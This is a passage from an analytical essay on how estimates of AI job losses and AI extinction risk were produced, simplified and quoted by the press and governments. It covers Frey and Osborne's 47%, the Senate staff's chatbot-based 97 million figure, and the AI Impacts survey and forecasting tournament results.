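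The claim that computers threaten 47% of American jobs comes from *The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, both at Oxford. To estimate which existing jobs computers might become able to do, they started with O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the tasks and skills in each occupation. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read the entries for the 70 occupations they felt surest about and labelled each one 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if it could not.

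To score the rest, Frey and Osborne picked nine O\*NET variables for abilities and conditions that computers handled badly, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. They then trained a classifier, a program that learned from the 70 examples which combinations of the nine variables went with a label of 1. The classifier gave each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable. Frey and Osborne called occupations above 0.7 high risk, and these employed 47% of American workers in 2010.

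Frey and Osborne checked the classifier by training it on half of the labelled occupations and testing it on the other half, and they repeated this 100 times. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, it ranked the pair correctly about 89% of the time. The labels therefore followed a pattern in the nine variables, but the test did not show whether they were right. The American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* points to cases where the model contradicted the labels, such as restaurant servers, whom Frey and Osborne had labelled not automatable and the model gave a 94% chance of automation. They expected the model to correct mistaken labels, but servers were among the occupations they had felt surest about, so the result is at least as much a reason to doubt the model as to doubt the label.

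"The Future of Employment" gives no date beyond "perhaps a decade or two", leaves out any jobs that new technology might create, and explicitly makes no forecast of the future mix of occupations. Its 47% is the share of 2010 workers in occupations that machines might one day be technically able to do. Employment has grown since then, but neither that growth nor a wave of layoffs would show whether the estimate is right.

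Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, kept Frey and Osborne's scores and 70% cut-off but dropped the assumption that everyone in an occupation does the same work. They used an international survey in which workers reported what they did at work. They gave each American respondent the old score for their occupation, used a regression to estimate how the scores varied with people's tasks and other characteristics, and used the result to give each worker a new score. Only 9% of American workers scored 70% or higher, and the average across 21 rich countries was also 9%.

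The tasks within a job affect how easily it can be automated. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance of automation, but only 24% of these clerks do their job with neither group work nor face-to-face contact, both of which were hard to automate. For retail salespeople, the figures were 92% and 4%.

Some of the drop from 47% to 9% probably comes from the statistical method, though. A regression predicts averages, which are less extreme than the scores that go into them. If the survey answers had contained no information about automation, the regression would have given every worker the same score, near the middle of the scale, and the share above 70% would have been zero. The 9% is good evidence that the 47% was fragile, but it is also fragile itself. PwC, an accountancy firm, reworked the same survey in 2017 with a different algorithm and got 38% for the United States.

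All of these figures rest on the same judgements about 70 occupations, made in Oxford before 2013, so the disagreement was not about machines. Readers could not have used later employment data to decide which figure to believe.

### Who quoted which figure

The 47% estimate received attention first. The Economist featured it in January 2014, and in 2015 the BBC built a web page, based on Frey and Osborne's work, where readers could look up the risk to their own occupation. The later 9% estimate led to calmer headlines, such as the World Economic Forum's *A robot is coming for your job? Well, probably not* (2016). The 47% estimate was still being cited despite criticism in June 2025, when Atkinson's *No, AI Robots Won't Take All Our Jobs* (2025) used it as an example of an alarm that people should have learned to distrust.

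Governments used both estimates. Andy Haldane, then chief economist of the Bank of England, applied Frey and Osborne's approach in a 2015 speech and estimated that 15 million British jobs were at risk. A White House report of December 2016 gave researchers' estimates of threatened jobs as a range of 9 to 47 percent. This made a conflict between two methods look like one imprecise estimate, and a reader might reasonably have settled on a middle figure that neither group of researchers had found.

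Other officials wanted better estimates. Germany's labour ministry commissioned a task-based estimate for Germany from some of the same researchers who later produced the 9% estimate. Britain's Office for National Statistics also looked at tasks, and in 2019 it estimated that 7.4% of jobs in England were at high risk of automation. US Representative Darren Soto's AI JOBS Act of 2019 would have required the Labor Department to report on how AI was affecting the workforce.

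### Amodei's forecast for office jobs

In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (May 2025), Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The article gives no model or data behind either figure, and no probability. Strictly speaking, a claim that something "could" happen isn't disproved if it never does, so this forecast is harder to score than a p(doom).

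The two parts of the forecast aren't obviously consistent either. If a tenth of all workers held entry-level office jobs, and half of them lost those jobs and found no other work, unemployment would rise by five points, from a little over 4% to about 9%. For it to reach 20%, the group would have to be much larger or the losses would have to spread well beyond it.

Amodei said he was speaking out so that governments and other AI companies would prepare. He acknowledged that it was strange to warn people about a product he was selling, and that critics saw the warning as hype. He also suggested a "token tax" of perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model, which he admitted was not in his economic interest.

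Amodei's position has since changed more than once, as Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the remaining 10% and get far more done. This is a version of the Jevons paradox, in which making something cheaper to use leads people to use more of it. By June he was arguing that lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology and calling for wage insurance and a universal basic income.

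The May argument depends on there being a remaining 10%, which is close to the main point on which AI developers and labour economists disagree. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* says that developers expect many millions of jobs to go, while people who study labour markets do not. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, replied to Amodei that such forecasts may underestimate how complex many office roles are, according to Kashmir Reader's *Nobel economist challenges Anthropic CEO's 'white-collar bloodbath' prediction* (2026). This is the same as the bookkeeping-clerk argument, which was strong against the technology of 2013, when machines struggled with conversation, but is weaker against systems that can talk, write and use a computer. A job may still include things these systems do badly.

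The Star's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026) reports that many economists had blamed rising unemployment among young graduates on interest rates and attributed dire predictions to ignorance of past technological revolutions. By April 2026, more of them were taking the threat AI poses to jobs seriously.

### Asking a chatbot for 97 million job losses

In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders released *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*, a report by the minority staff of the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. Its main finding was that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years, well over half the country's total.

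The staff had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, rate 15,638 tasks from O\*NET. For each task, the model chose whether AI technology, including machines, would within ten years be able to automate it fully, partially, only with a human involved, or not at all. The staff averaged the ratings for each occupation, counting core tasks twice as heavily as supplemental ones, and converted the average into a percentage of workers displaced. They multiplied that percentage by the occupation's 2023 employment and added up the results to get 97 million.

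Task ratings can't be converted directly into job losses. Suppose an occupation employs 1,000 people and has two core tasks and one supplemental task. A machine can fully do one core task and the supplemental one, but can't do the other core task at all. If a fully automatable task scores 1, an impossible one scores 0, and core tasks count double, the weighted average is (2 + 0 + 1) / 5, or 60%. Treating that score as the share of jobs lost would mean 600 job losses, even though all 1,000 people spend part of their time on a task no machine can do. We can't tell from the ratings whether the employer would let 600 people go and have the other 400 do only the remaining task, or keep everyone and sell more.

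Frey and Osborne would have labelled this occupation 0, because they required that a machine could do every task. The methods also disagree about real occupations:

| Occupation | Chance of automation (Frey and Osborne) | Jobs replaced in ten years (Senate HELP Committee minority staff) | Workers with neither group work nor face-to-face contact (Arntz and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bookkeeping clerks | 98% | 76% | 24% |
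| Retail salespeople | 92% | 62% | 4% |

The columns measure different things, so a figure in one can't be used to correct a figure in another. But a newspaper could describe any of these figures as the share of the job at risk.

Using a chatbot also weakened the evidence. The staff in effect used one non-expert respondent in place of a panel of experts. GPT-4.1's training text presumably included a decade of articles about the 47% estimate, so its ratings are hardly independent of earlier guesses. The staff admitted that no one knows exactly what will happen and presented the result as one potential future with "all the inherent limitations of ChatGPT".

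Headlines gave the number without those caveats, as in Fore's *100 million jobs could be wiped out from the U.S. alone* (2025) and Sullivan's *The US could lose 100 million jobs in the next 10 years* (2025). Reporters did disclose the method in the articles themselves. Sullivan called the report "ChatGPT-assisted" in his first sentence, and Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025) described a ChatGPT-based analysis.

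The published replies came mostly from think tanks that favour light regulation. Pethokoukis (2025), in *Bernie Sanders' misguided AI jobs panic*, objected that the staff had treated automated tasks as lost workers. He said the method was unclear and that he might have misread it, but his reading matches the staff's own description. He also asked ChatGPT to assess the report, and its harsh answer proves as little as the original ratings did. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, in *Bernie Sanders' Worker Dystopia* (2025), called the method fundamentally flawed and questioned what ChatGPT could know about the subject.

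Rinehart (2025), in *Senator Sanders' AI Report Ignores the Data on AI and Inequality*, argued that the staff had left out normal turnover. Between 4 and 6 million Americans leave or lose a job every month, or 480–720 million over a decade, so 100 million more would be a fairly small addition. This comparison favours the sceptics too much, because most of those people quit, and their jobs are usually still there for someone else. A better benchmark is ITIF's figure that about 6% of workers lose their jobs each year because of downsizing or closures. With Rinehart's workforce of 170 million, that is roughly 100 million over ten years. If the Senate figure were right, it would about double the normal rate of layoffs, though this comparison doesn't show how many new jobs would appear.

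Rinehart made a better point about method. He recalled that a small change in approach had once moved the estimate from 47% to 9%, and he saw no reason to think the new model was any sturdier. (He credited the 9% to PwC, which suggests how loosely these numbers travel even among people who follow them closely.)

### What the employment data show so far

The Yale Budget Lab tracks how the mix of American occupations has changed since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Its measure is the share of workers who would have to change occupation to turn the old mix into the new one. In its first report, in October 2025, the Lab found that the mix had changed only about one percentage point more than it had at the same stage of the internet's spread, and that some of the change had begun before ChatGPT came out. Fortune's *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* (2026) reported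 in February that the Lab still saw no sign of disruption. The article also raised the possibility of "AI-washing", where companies blame AI for layoffs they wanted to make anyway.

A series like this would detect a collapse in one kind of work but not losses that fell equally on every occupation, since the mix of occupations would stay the same. It also provides little evidence about whether employers have stopped hiring beginners.

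Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. As Lichtenberg reports, he found that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose jobs involve many tasks that people automate with Claude, Anthropic's model, than among workers in less exposed jobs. Unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, and McCrory did not expect AI to make it noticeably higher by July 2027. His forecast is much better than most in this dispute because anyone can check it then. A company economist has an interest in reassuring people, but McCrory was contradicting his chief executive, and the unemployment figures came from the government.

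He did see weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs, in line with the best-known evidence on the other side of the dispute. That evidence is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a 2025 study of payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford. It found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Their August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", puts the gap at 19%.

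A relative gap can be much larger than the actual loss of jobs. If employment in exposed jobs falls by 5% while it grows by 17% elsewhere, the gap is 19%. It is also unclear whether AI is the cause. Remote work could explain the gap too, because the jobs most exposed to AI are largely desk jobs that people can do from home, and a manager who rarely sees new recruits may prefer to hire someone who needs no training. This would hurt young workers and spare experienced ones, as AI would. In 2025 the Stanford group reported that their result held up when they left out occupations suited to remote work. That counts against remote work as the whole explanation, but few highly exposed jobs remain after such a cut, so the check is weaker than it sounds. Another possible cause is the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared.

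In September 2026 Wu found no spike in graduate unemployment. This can be consistent with the Stanford gap, because a graduate who fails to get a job as a programmer may work in a shop or stay at university, and would not count as unemployed in either case. The affected group may also be too small to show up in national figures. If young workers in highly exposed jobs were 1% of the workforce, a 19% fall in their employment would raise the national unemployment rate by at most 0.2 percentage points, about the smallest monthly change the official survey can reliably detect.

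So far the data are consistent with a modest effect on beginners in some occupations, or possibly none, but not with AI already replacing office workers on a large scale. However, Amodei's deadline is May 2030, and the figures from June 2026 can't reflect what companies will do with models released since. For unemployment in the United States to reach even 10% by May 2030, about 10 million more people would have to be out of work. An increase that large would be obvious, so this dispute, unlike the one over extinction, will probably end.

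### Public expectations and the bills in Congress

Most of the public expects job losses that the statistics don't yet show. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults in which 71% thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. Only 5% expected more jobs, the same share as in 2024.

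Most Americans therefore held this view before either Amodei or the Senate staff published a number. The share has risen unevenly since then, by 12 points among adults under 30 (from 61% to 73%) but only three among those aged 50 to 64 (from 69% to 72%). This suggests that experience mattered more than the forecasts, since everyone could read the same headlines but young people were the ones looking for entry-level jobs and probably using chatbots the most. However, young people also follow different media, and a poll every two years can't separate the effect of experience from that of the forecasts. Pew did not ask how many jobs people expected to disappear, so the answers can't show whether anyone believes a figure like 100 million. More frequent data are scarce, and Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) relies on two YouGov surveys because so few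 polls have repeated the same question for years.

The Senate staff's report recommended many measures, including a 32-hour working week, a robot tax, and requirements that large companies give workers 20% of their stock and 45% of board seats. Sanders had introduced a bill for the shorter week in March 2024 and campaigned on the stock and board requirements in 2019, so a chatbot's estimate from 2025 can't have been the reason for those proposals. The report used the estimate symbolically, to support existing positions, and a figure of 10 million would have worked nearly as well.

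The same list contains a request for data. The WARN Act requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs. The staff wanted it to cover smaller layoffs too, and to make companies report when automation was the cause. A month later Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require major companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many vacancies they had left unfilled.

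When Hawley announced the bill, he said that experts projected unemployment of 10–20% within five years. That was Amodei's range, but he is one executive and had said only that unemployment could rise that far. The bill would be just as useful if the true figure were 5%, or if AI created more jobs than it removed. Amodei's number may have helped put the subject on the agenda, which would be conceptual use, but it did not determine anything in the bill's text.

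Some legislators cited layoffs rather than forecasts. In a report on AI and jobs, the Office of Rep. Foushee (2025), a North Carolina Democrat, called for more retraining and quoted a count of 153,074 job cuts announced in October 2025, which it described as the highest monthly total since 2003. The report misquoted the original count, which anyone can look up. The total was the highest for any October since 2003, but employers had announced far more cuts in March 2025. They also blamed AI for only about a fifth of the October cuts.

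Legislators who cited the disputed numbers generally either attached them to measures they already supported or asked for better information. Asking for information was the sensible response, given how weak the numbers were, but the bills might not produce it because they rely on employers to explain their own decisions. A company may blame AI to impress investors, or avoid mentioning it for fear of bad publicity. New York added a box for automation to its layoff notices in March 2025, and no company ticked it in the first months. Payroll records like those in the Stanford study don't depend on employers' explanations, but researchers then have to work out the cause themselves, and they still disagree about it.

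## 2022 to 2023: survey answers become headlines

In the spring of 2023, speakers, opinion writers and reporters repeated the claim that half of AI researchers think there is at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction. The claim came from a survey that 738 machine-learning researchers answered in the summer of 2022. No question in it was about extinction alone, and only some of the answers matched the claim.

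### The 2022 questionnaire

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field since 2016. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes the second round, for which Grace's team wrote to about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 738 (17%) replied, some only in part.

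For the main question about consequences, participants had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% between five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5%, but 48% of participants gave it at least 10% and 25% gave it zero. The average was 14% for the worst outcome and 24% for the best.

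To find out what people meant by "extremely bad", the team asked random subsets of participants one of two more specific questions. One asked how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median of its 149 answers was 5%. The other asked how likely "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" is to cause the same outcome, and the median of its 162 answers was 10%.

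These medians are inconsistent because the one for losing control of AI is higher. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than the disaster itself. AI Impacts suggests that the result could be due to chance, since different people answered each question, or that people may have found a specific story more plausible than a general one.

"Half of AI researchers" could therefore refer to the 48% who gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, or to the half of a much smaller group who gave at least a 10% chance of a disaster through loss of control. The slogan best fits the question about extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, but the median answer to that question was 5%, so fewer than half of its 149 respondents can have answered 10% or more.

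### How the slogan formed

AI Impacts announced the results in August 2022 in a post titled *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* It gave the median estimate of 5% for an extremely bad outcome and noted that this was unchanged from 2016. Most of the attention came the following spring, after the release of ChatGPT. By late May 2023, AI Impacts had listed ten notable citations of the survey. Nine were from 2023, and five of those were in the New York Times. Since the figures had been public for months, they probably became famous because of the new interest in AI rather than causing it.

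The wording changed as people repeated the result. On 12 March 2023 the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein quoted the loss-of-control question in full and correctly gave its median as 10%. He didn't mention that the median for the more general question was 5%. He then asked readers whether they would work on a technology with a 10% chance of wiping out humanity, leaving out disempowerment, which the survey question had also covered.

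In the same month, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, a group that campaigns against harmful technology design, gave a widely shared talk called "The AI Dilemma". They said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct because we cannot control AI. This kept the survey question's mention of loss of control but left out disempowerment. Two weeks later, in a New York Times essay written with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, they restored disempowerment but left out loss of control, which attached the 10% figure to the question whose median answer was 5%. In April, the physicist Max Tegmark left out both in an article for TIME, writing that half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction.

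The essay by Harari, Harris and Raskin also described the participants as top academics and researchers behind the leading AI companies, though Grace's team had chosen them only because they had published at one of two conferences. The essay compared humanity to passengers boarding an aeroplane when half its engineers say it has a 10% chance of crashing. Aircraft engineers would base such a number on tests and crash records, and even the reactor analysts of the 1970s had failure rates for pumps and valves, but the survey participants had no comparable data.

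The short versions also left out the response rate and the quarter of participants who answered zero. If 17% of the people AI Impacts contacted replied, and 48% of those gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, that group was about 8% of everyone contacted. The 83% who didn't reply may well have thought the same, but the survey has no data on their views.

Some readers on online forums noticed the small subsamples, and a few wrongly took 149 answers from 738 participants to mean that four out of five people had declined to answer. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which mainly covers the 2023 round, Grace explains that her team sent most questions to a random fraction of participants so that the survey could cover more topics. In 2023, an average of 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. With a random subsample of 162, a share near one half is uncertain by about eight percentage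 points either way, but the subsampling doesn't bias the result.

### The 2023 survey and the 5% headlines

The next round, in October 2023, was much larger. Grace's team wrote to around 20,000 researchers who had published at any of six venues, up from two, and 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported the results for all the earlier questions and a new one that added a deadline. About half of the participants got the general question on extinction or disempowerment, and about a quarter got each of the other two versions.

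| What participants gave a probability for | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming machines come to outdo humans at every task | 5% | 5% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 5% | 5% |
| The same, through human inability to control AI | 10% | 10% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI within 100 years | not asked | 5% |

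The loss-of-control question again had the higher median, this time with several hundred people answering each version. That makes chance a less likely explanation and suggests that the wording raised people's answers. Adding a 100-year deadline did not change the median. Either most participants expected any disaster to come within a century, or they paid little attention to the deadline.

The share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance on the "extremely bad" question fell from 48% to 38%. The wider range of venues may explain part of the drop. Still, the larger survey available in 2024 no longer supported the claim about "half of AI researchers" on the original question. On the three versions about extinction or disempowerment, the share ranged from 41% to 51%, and only the loss-of-control version exceeded half.

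"At least 10%" also became "more than 10%". IFLScience quotes a passage in which Grace and colleagues wrote "greater than 10 percent", although they wrote "at least" elsewhere. The difference matters more here than it would for a measured quantity, because people asked for a probability favor round numbers, and many choose exactly 10%. Field later cited the survey as finding that roughly 40% of researchers gave more than 10%.

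When the results came out in January 2024, most reporters used the median. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the headlines as all being variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Several got the details wrong. Gizmodo reported a 5% chance that AI will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity, which combined the loss-of-control question with the median from the general one. IFLScience called the 5% a mean, but the mean for the general question was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high answers. Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) and TIME both made clear that most participants had answered 5% or higher, and TIME also kept the words "or similarly severe outcomes".

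The public heard "10%" in 2023 and "5%" in 2024, although researchers' median answers had not changed. Both figures can be fair summaries. If many people answer zero, many answer 5% or 10%, and some answer 50%, a writer can truthfully report that the median is 5%, that the mean is 16%, or that a large minority answered 10% or more.

### The fourth survey

Grace's team ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, though its own 2023 round was larger. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, or 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580.

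On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the median answer doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Researchers had probably become somewhat more worried, but not twice as worried. A median can jump like this when answers cluster on round numbers. If 51 people out of 100 say 5% and 49 say 10%, the median is 5%. If two people then move from 5% to 10%, the median becomes 10%, while the mean rises by only 0.1 percentage points.

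Across the three versions of the question combined, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered put the chance at 10% or more. The 2023 slogan, with disempowerment added back, was therefore about right for the people who replied in December 2024. But Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives quartiles showing that a quarter answered 25% or more and another quarter 1% or less, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. That overstates the disagreement a little, since most participants agreed that the chance was well above zero.

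The two news reports on the fourth survey that are easiest to compare with the coverage of 2023 were careful, though two articles prove little about the press in general. Portfolio warned readers that the figures did not refer only to extinction and were not measured frequencies. It also reported the researchers' view that the survey probably under-represents people at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on interviews with AI company insiders, used the survey as a check on the insiders' more alarming estimates and mentioned that only about a tenth of those contacted for the survey had replied.

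People keep citing old figures after newer ones appear. The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for halting the development of superintelligence. Its online supplement, *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, cites the 48% from 2022 but omits the 38% from the larger 2023 survey. The supplement is still far more accurate than the slogan, because it gives the sample size and keeps the phrase "extremely bad", though it calls the participants conference attendees when they were authors. Similarly, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the answers of 241 AI models with those of the researchers surveyed in 2023. Like the Senate staff's chatbot ratings of jobs, the models' answers are hardly independent of earlier human guesses.

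### Who replied, and what their answers are worth

People who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a survey about it. When *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) presented the 2023 results online, one reader objected that researchers who see little risk may not have opened the survey, and would have given lower risk estimates if they had.

If researchers who would give an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share of such researchers in 2023 would be about 23% instead of 38%. That is much lower, but still nearly a quarter of researchers.

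Grace thinks the bias is small. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, the team offered payment, and about 95% of people who answered any question went on to the end, so few can have left in protest when extinction came up. She also argues that the response rate is normal, since an analysis of 199 surveys led her to expect around 10% for a mailing this large. That is reasonable, but a survey with a normal response rate can still have as much bias as surveys usually do.

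Her best evidence comes from participants who are unlikely to have joined out of worry about AI. The survey asked how much thought participants had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. The overall 5% median therefore can't be the result of committed activists replying in large numbers. Dismissive researchers may still have ignored the invitation, but the survey was vaguely worded, so they would have had to guess its topic.

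However, the same result raises doubts about calling the 5% an expert estimate. People who had discussed the subject a few times at most gave the same median as the whole group, and those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher answers. Researchers who publish at machine-learning conferences understand how current systems work, but Field found that many of them barely know the main arguments about AI risk. Their 5% may therefore be closer to an educated layperson's guess.

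Results from a more obviously self-selected group show how much selection can matter. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people attending an AI risk event at Harvard answered an adapted version of the general question. Their median answer before the event was in the 40–60% band. Selection is only part of the explanation, because the organisers had also changed the wording slightly and offered ranges instead of a blank space, and AI had advanced in the two years since the 2023 survey. But a tenfold difference makes it hard to believe that AI Impacts had drawn a similarly worried group.

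Critics also point to the effect of wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists framing, selection and anchoring as the main limits of expert surveys. The clearest example of framing comes from AI Impacts' own data on timing. In 2023 participants gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. When the question was instead when all occupations would become fully automatable, the even-odds date was 2116. The two questions are not identical, but few people would defend a 69-year gap between the answers.

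Grace accepts this criticism and says it is why her team asks similar questions in several ways. Answers on extinction vary less than those on timing, with medians of 5% or 10% every time, though another group's 2019 survey got 2% with slightly different wording. But AI Impacts always asks for a percentage, and the public gives far lower answers when asked for odds alongside examples of rare events. Grace replies that researchers who meant one in a million would have entered 0% or 1%, not 5%. This is persuasive for most participants, though nobody has tested the odds format on a large sample of AI researchers.

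More importantly, Grace concedes that it is unclear how much of the 5% refers to everyone dying, because some participants mentioned disasters other than extinction in their written comments. She says that simplifying the result to a "risk of extinction" can mislead people, and nearly every popular version simplified it that way.

As for accuracy, nobody can show that these researchers are good at such forecasts. Breezy Scroll quotes the philosopher Émile Torres, who said that polls of AI experts "don't have a good track record" of predicting the field's progress. Grace and colleagues agree that the forecasts aren't a reliable guide to what will happen. She defends the survey on a narrower ground. People used to say that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction, and that would have been a good reason for the public to relax. The survey refuted this even if every number in it is wrong.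 (Whether rough guesses should also guide policy is a separate dispute, covered in a later section.)

### A forecasting tournament with two answers

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get better answers by including people with a record of accurate forecasts and giving everyone time to debate the questions. Its Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, around the time of the second AI Impacts survey, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers. Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues published the results in July 2023.

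Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and later in mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts again. The organisers paid for accuracy on questions that would resolve within a few years. They could not do this for questions about 2100, so they also asked participants to predict each other's answers and rewarded the closest predictions. This gives people a reason to think carefully about long-range questions, but it rewards understanding other people's opinions, which may all be wrong.

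| Outcome by 2100, caused by AI | Superforecasters' median | AI experts' median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| A catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |

The AI experts' 3% is fairly close to the 5% that AI Impacts found, given that the 3% covers only extinction and only this century. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is about an eighth of the experts' figure. Estimates also varied hugely within the groups. Among 88 superforecasters, the highest extinction estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one, so the median doesn't mean that they agreed on a figure near 0.38%.

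Months of debate did little to close the gap between the groups. The people most and least worried about AI gave similar forecasts for most events up to 2030, so disagreement about the near future couldn't explain the gap. Worried people and sceptics also barely changed their views in the institute's 2023 exercise.

The superforecasters' track record comes from short-range questions, and their later results on AI were poor. In 2025 the institute scored the tournament forecasts whose deadlines had passed. Superforecasters had on average given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it that July. Across all the scored questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. A person's accuracy also did not predict how much long-run risk they saw, so the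 scores give no reason to prefer the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% to the experts' 3%.

The tournament had its own selection problem. About 42% of the experts said they had attended a meeting of the effective altruism community, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Only 29 AI experts answered the question on extinction by 2100. The AI Impacts survey had a much broader sample, but the tournament had clearer definitions and its participants spent far longer on each answer.

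The tournament produced no slogan to match "half of AI researchers". The Economist covered it prominently in July 2023, with a subheading describing superforecasters as more optimistic than AI experts. This account of the disagreement was accurate but harder to repeat in a speech. Later writers sometimes simplified it by quoting only one side. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a 2026 article about a different expert panel, gives the tournament's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI this century as near 3%. It leaves out the superforecasters, who made up more than half of the participants.

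The institute's later work got more attention. In September 2026 Bloomberg asked whether AI will kill us all, in an article published in Greek as Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*. It said that nobody knows, but called the institute's polls of experts and forecasters the best attempt at an answer it knew of.

### A warning without a number

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety released its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence signed by hundreds of AI scientists and company leaders. According to the statement, reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It includes no probability or date. Its stated aim was to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks.

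Because the statement gave no probability, people with very different estimates could sign it, including some who would not have signed one that said "10%". Among the signatories that If Anyone Builds It quotes, Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind put her chance of dying from AI before 2100 at about 20%, Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, thought doom 70% likely, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave more than 80%. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had said in 2011 that the risk might be 5% or 50% and that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

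The statement also gave critics less to attack. They could dispute the comparison with nuclear war or question the signatories' motives, but there was no response rate to criticize. The sentence was harder to shorten into a stronger claim than the survey results had been. But readers learned nothing from it about the size of the risk, since someone who thinks extinction has a one-in-a-thousand chance could sign it as sincerely as Hendrycks.

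The statement and the surveys reached people in such different ways that nobody can say which persuaded more of them. Researchers still use both. Field's survey, for example, cites the statement as evidence that prominent scientists are worried, and AI Impacts for how many researchers share the concern. More than three years later, Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, begins his account of the fear of AI with the statement. He quotes it almost word for word, which few people did when quoting the 2022 survey. He calls it a "rallying cry" and is hostile to what he sees as the AI industry's taste for doomsday stories.

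## 2023 to 2025: governments encounter the estimates

Between 2023 and 2025, officials in the United States, Britain and the European Union heard many AI risk estimates and repeated a few. Nobody has shown that any official based a rule on an estimate. Officials asked about probabilities in conversation, but they wrote their laws and reports mainly around what an AI system can do and how much computing power went into training it.

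### Senate hearings in 2023

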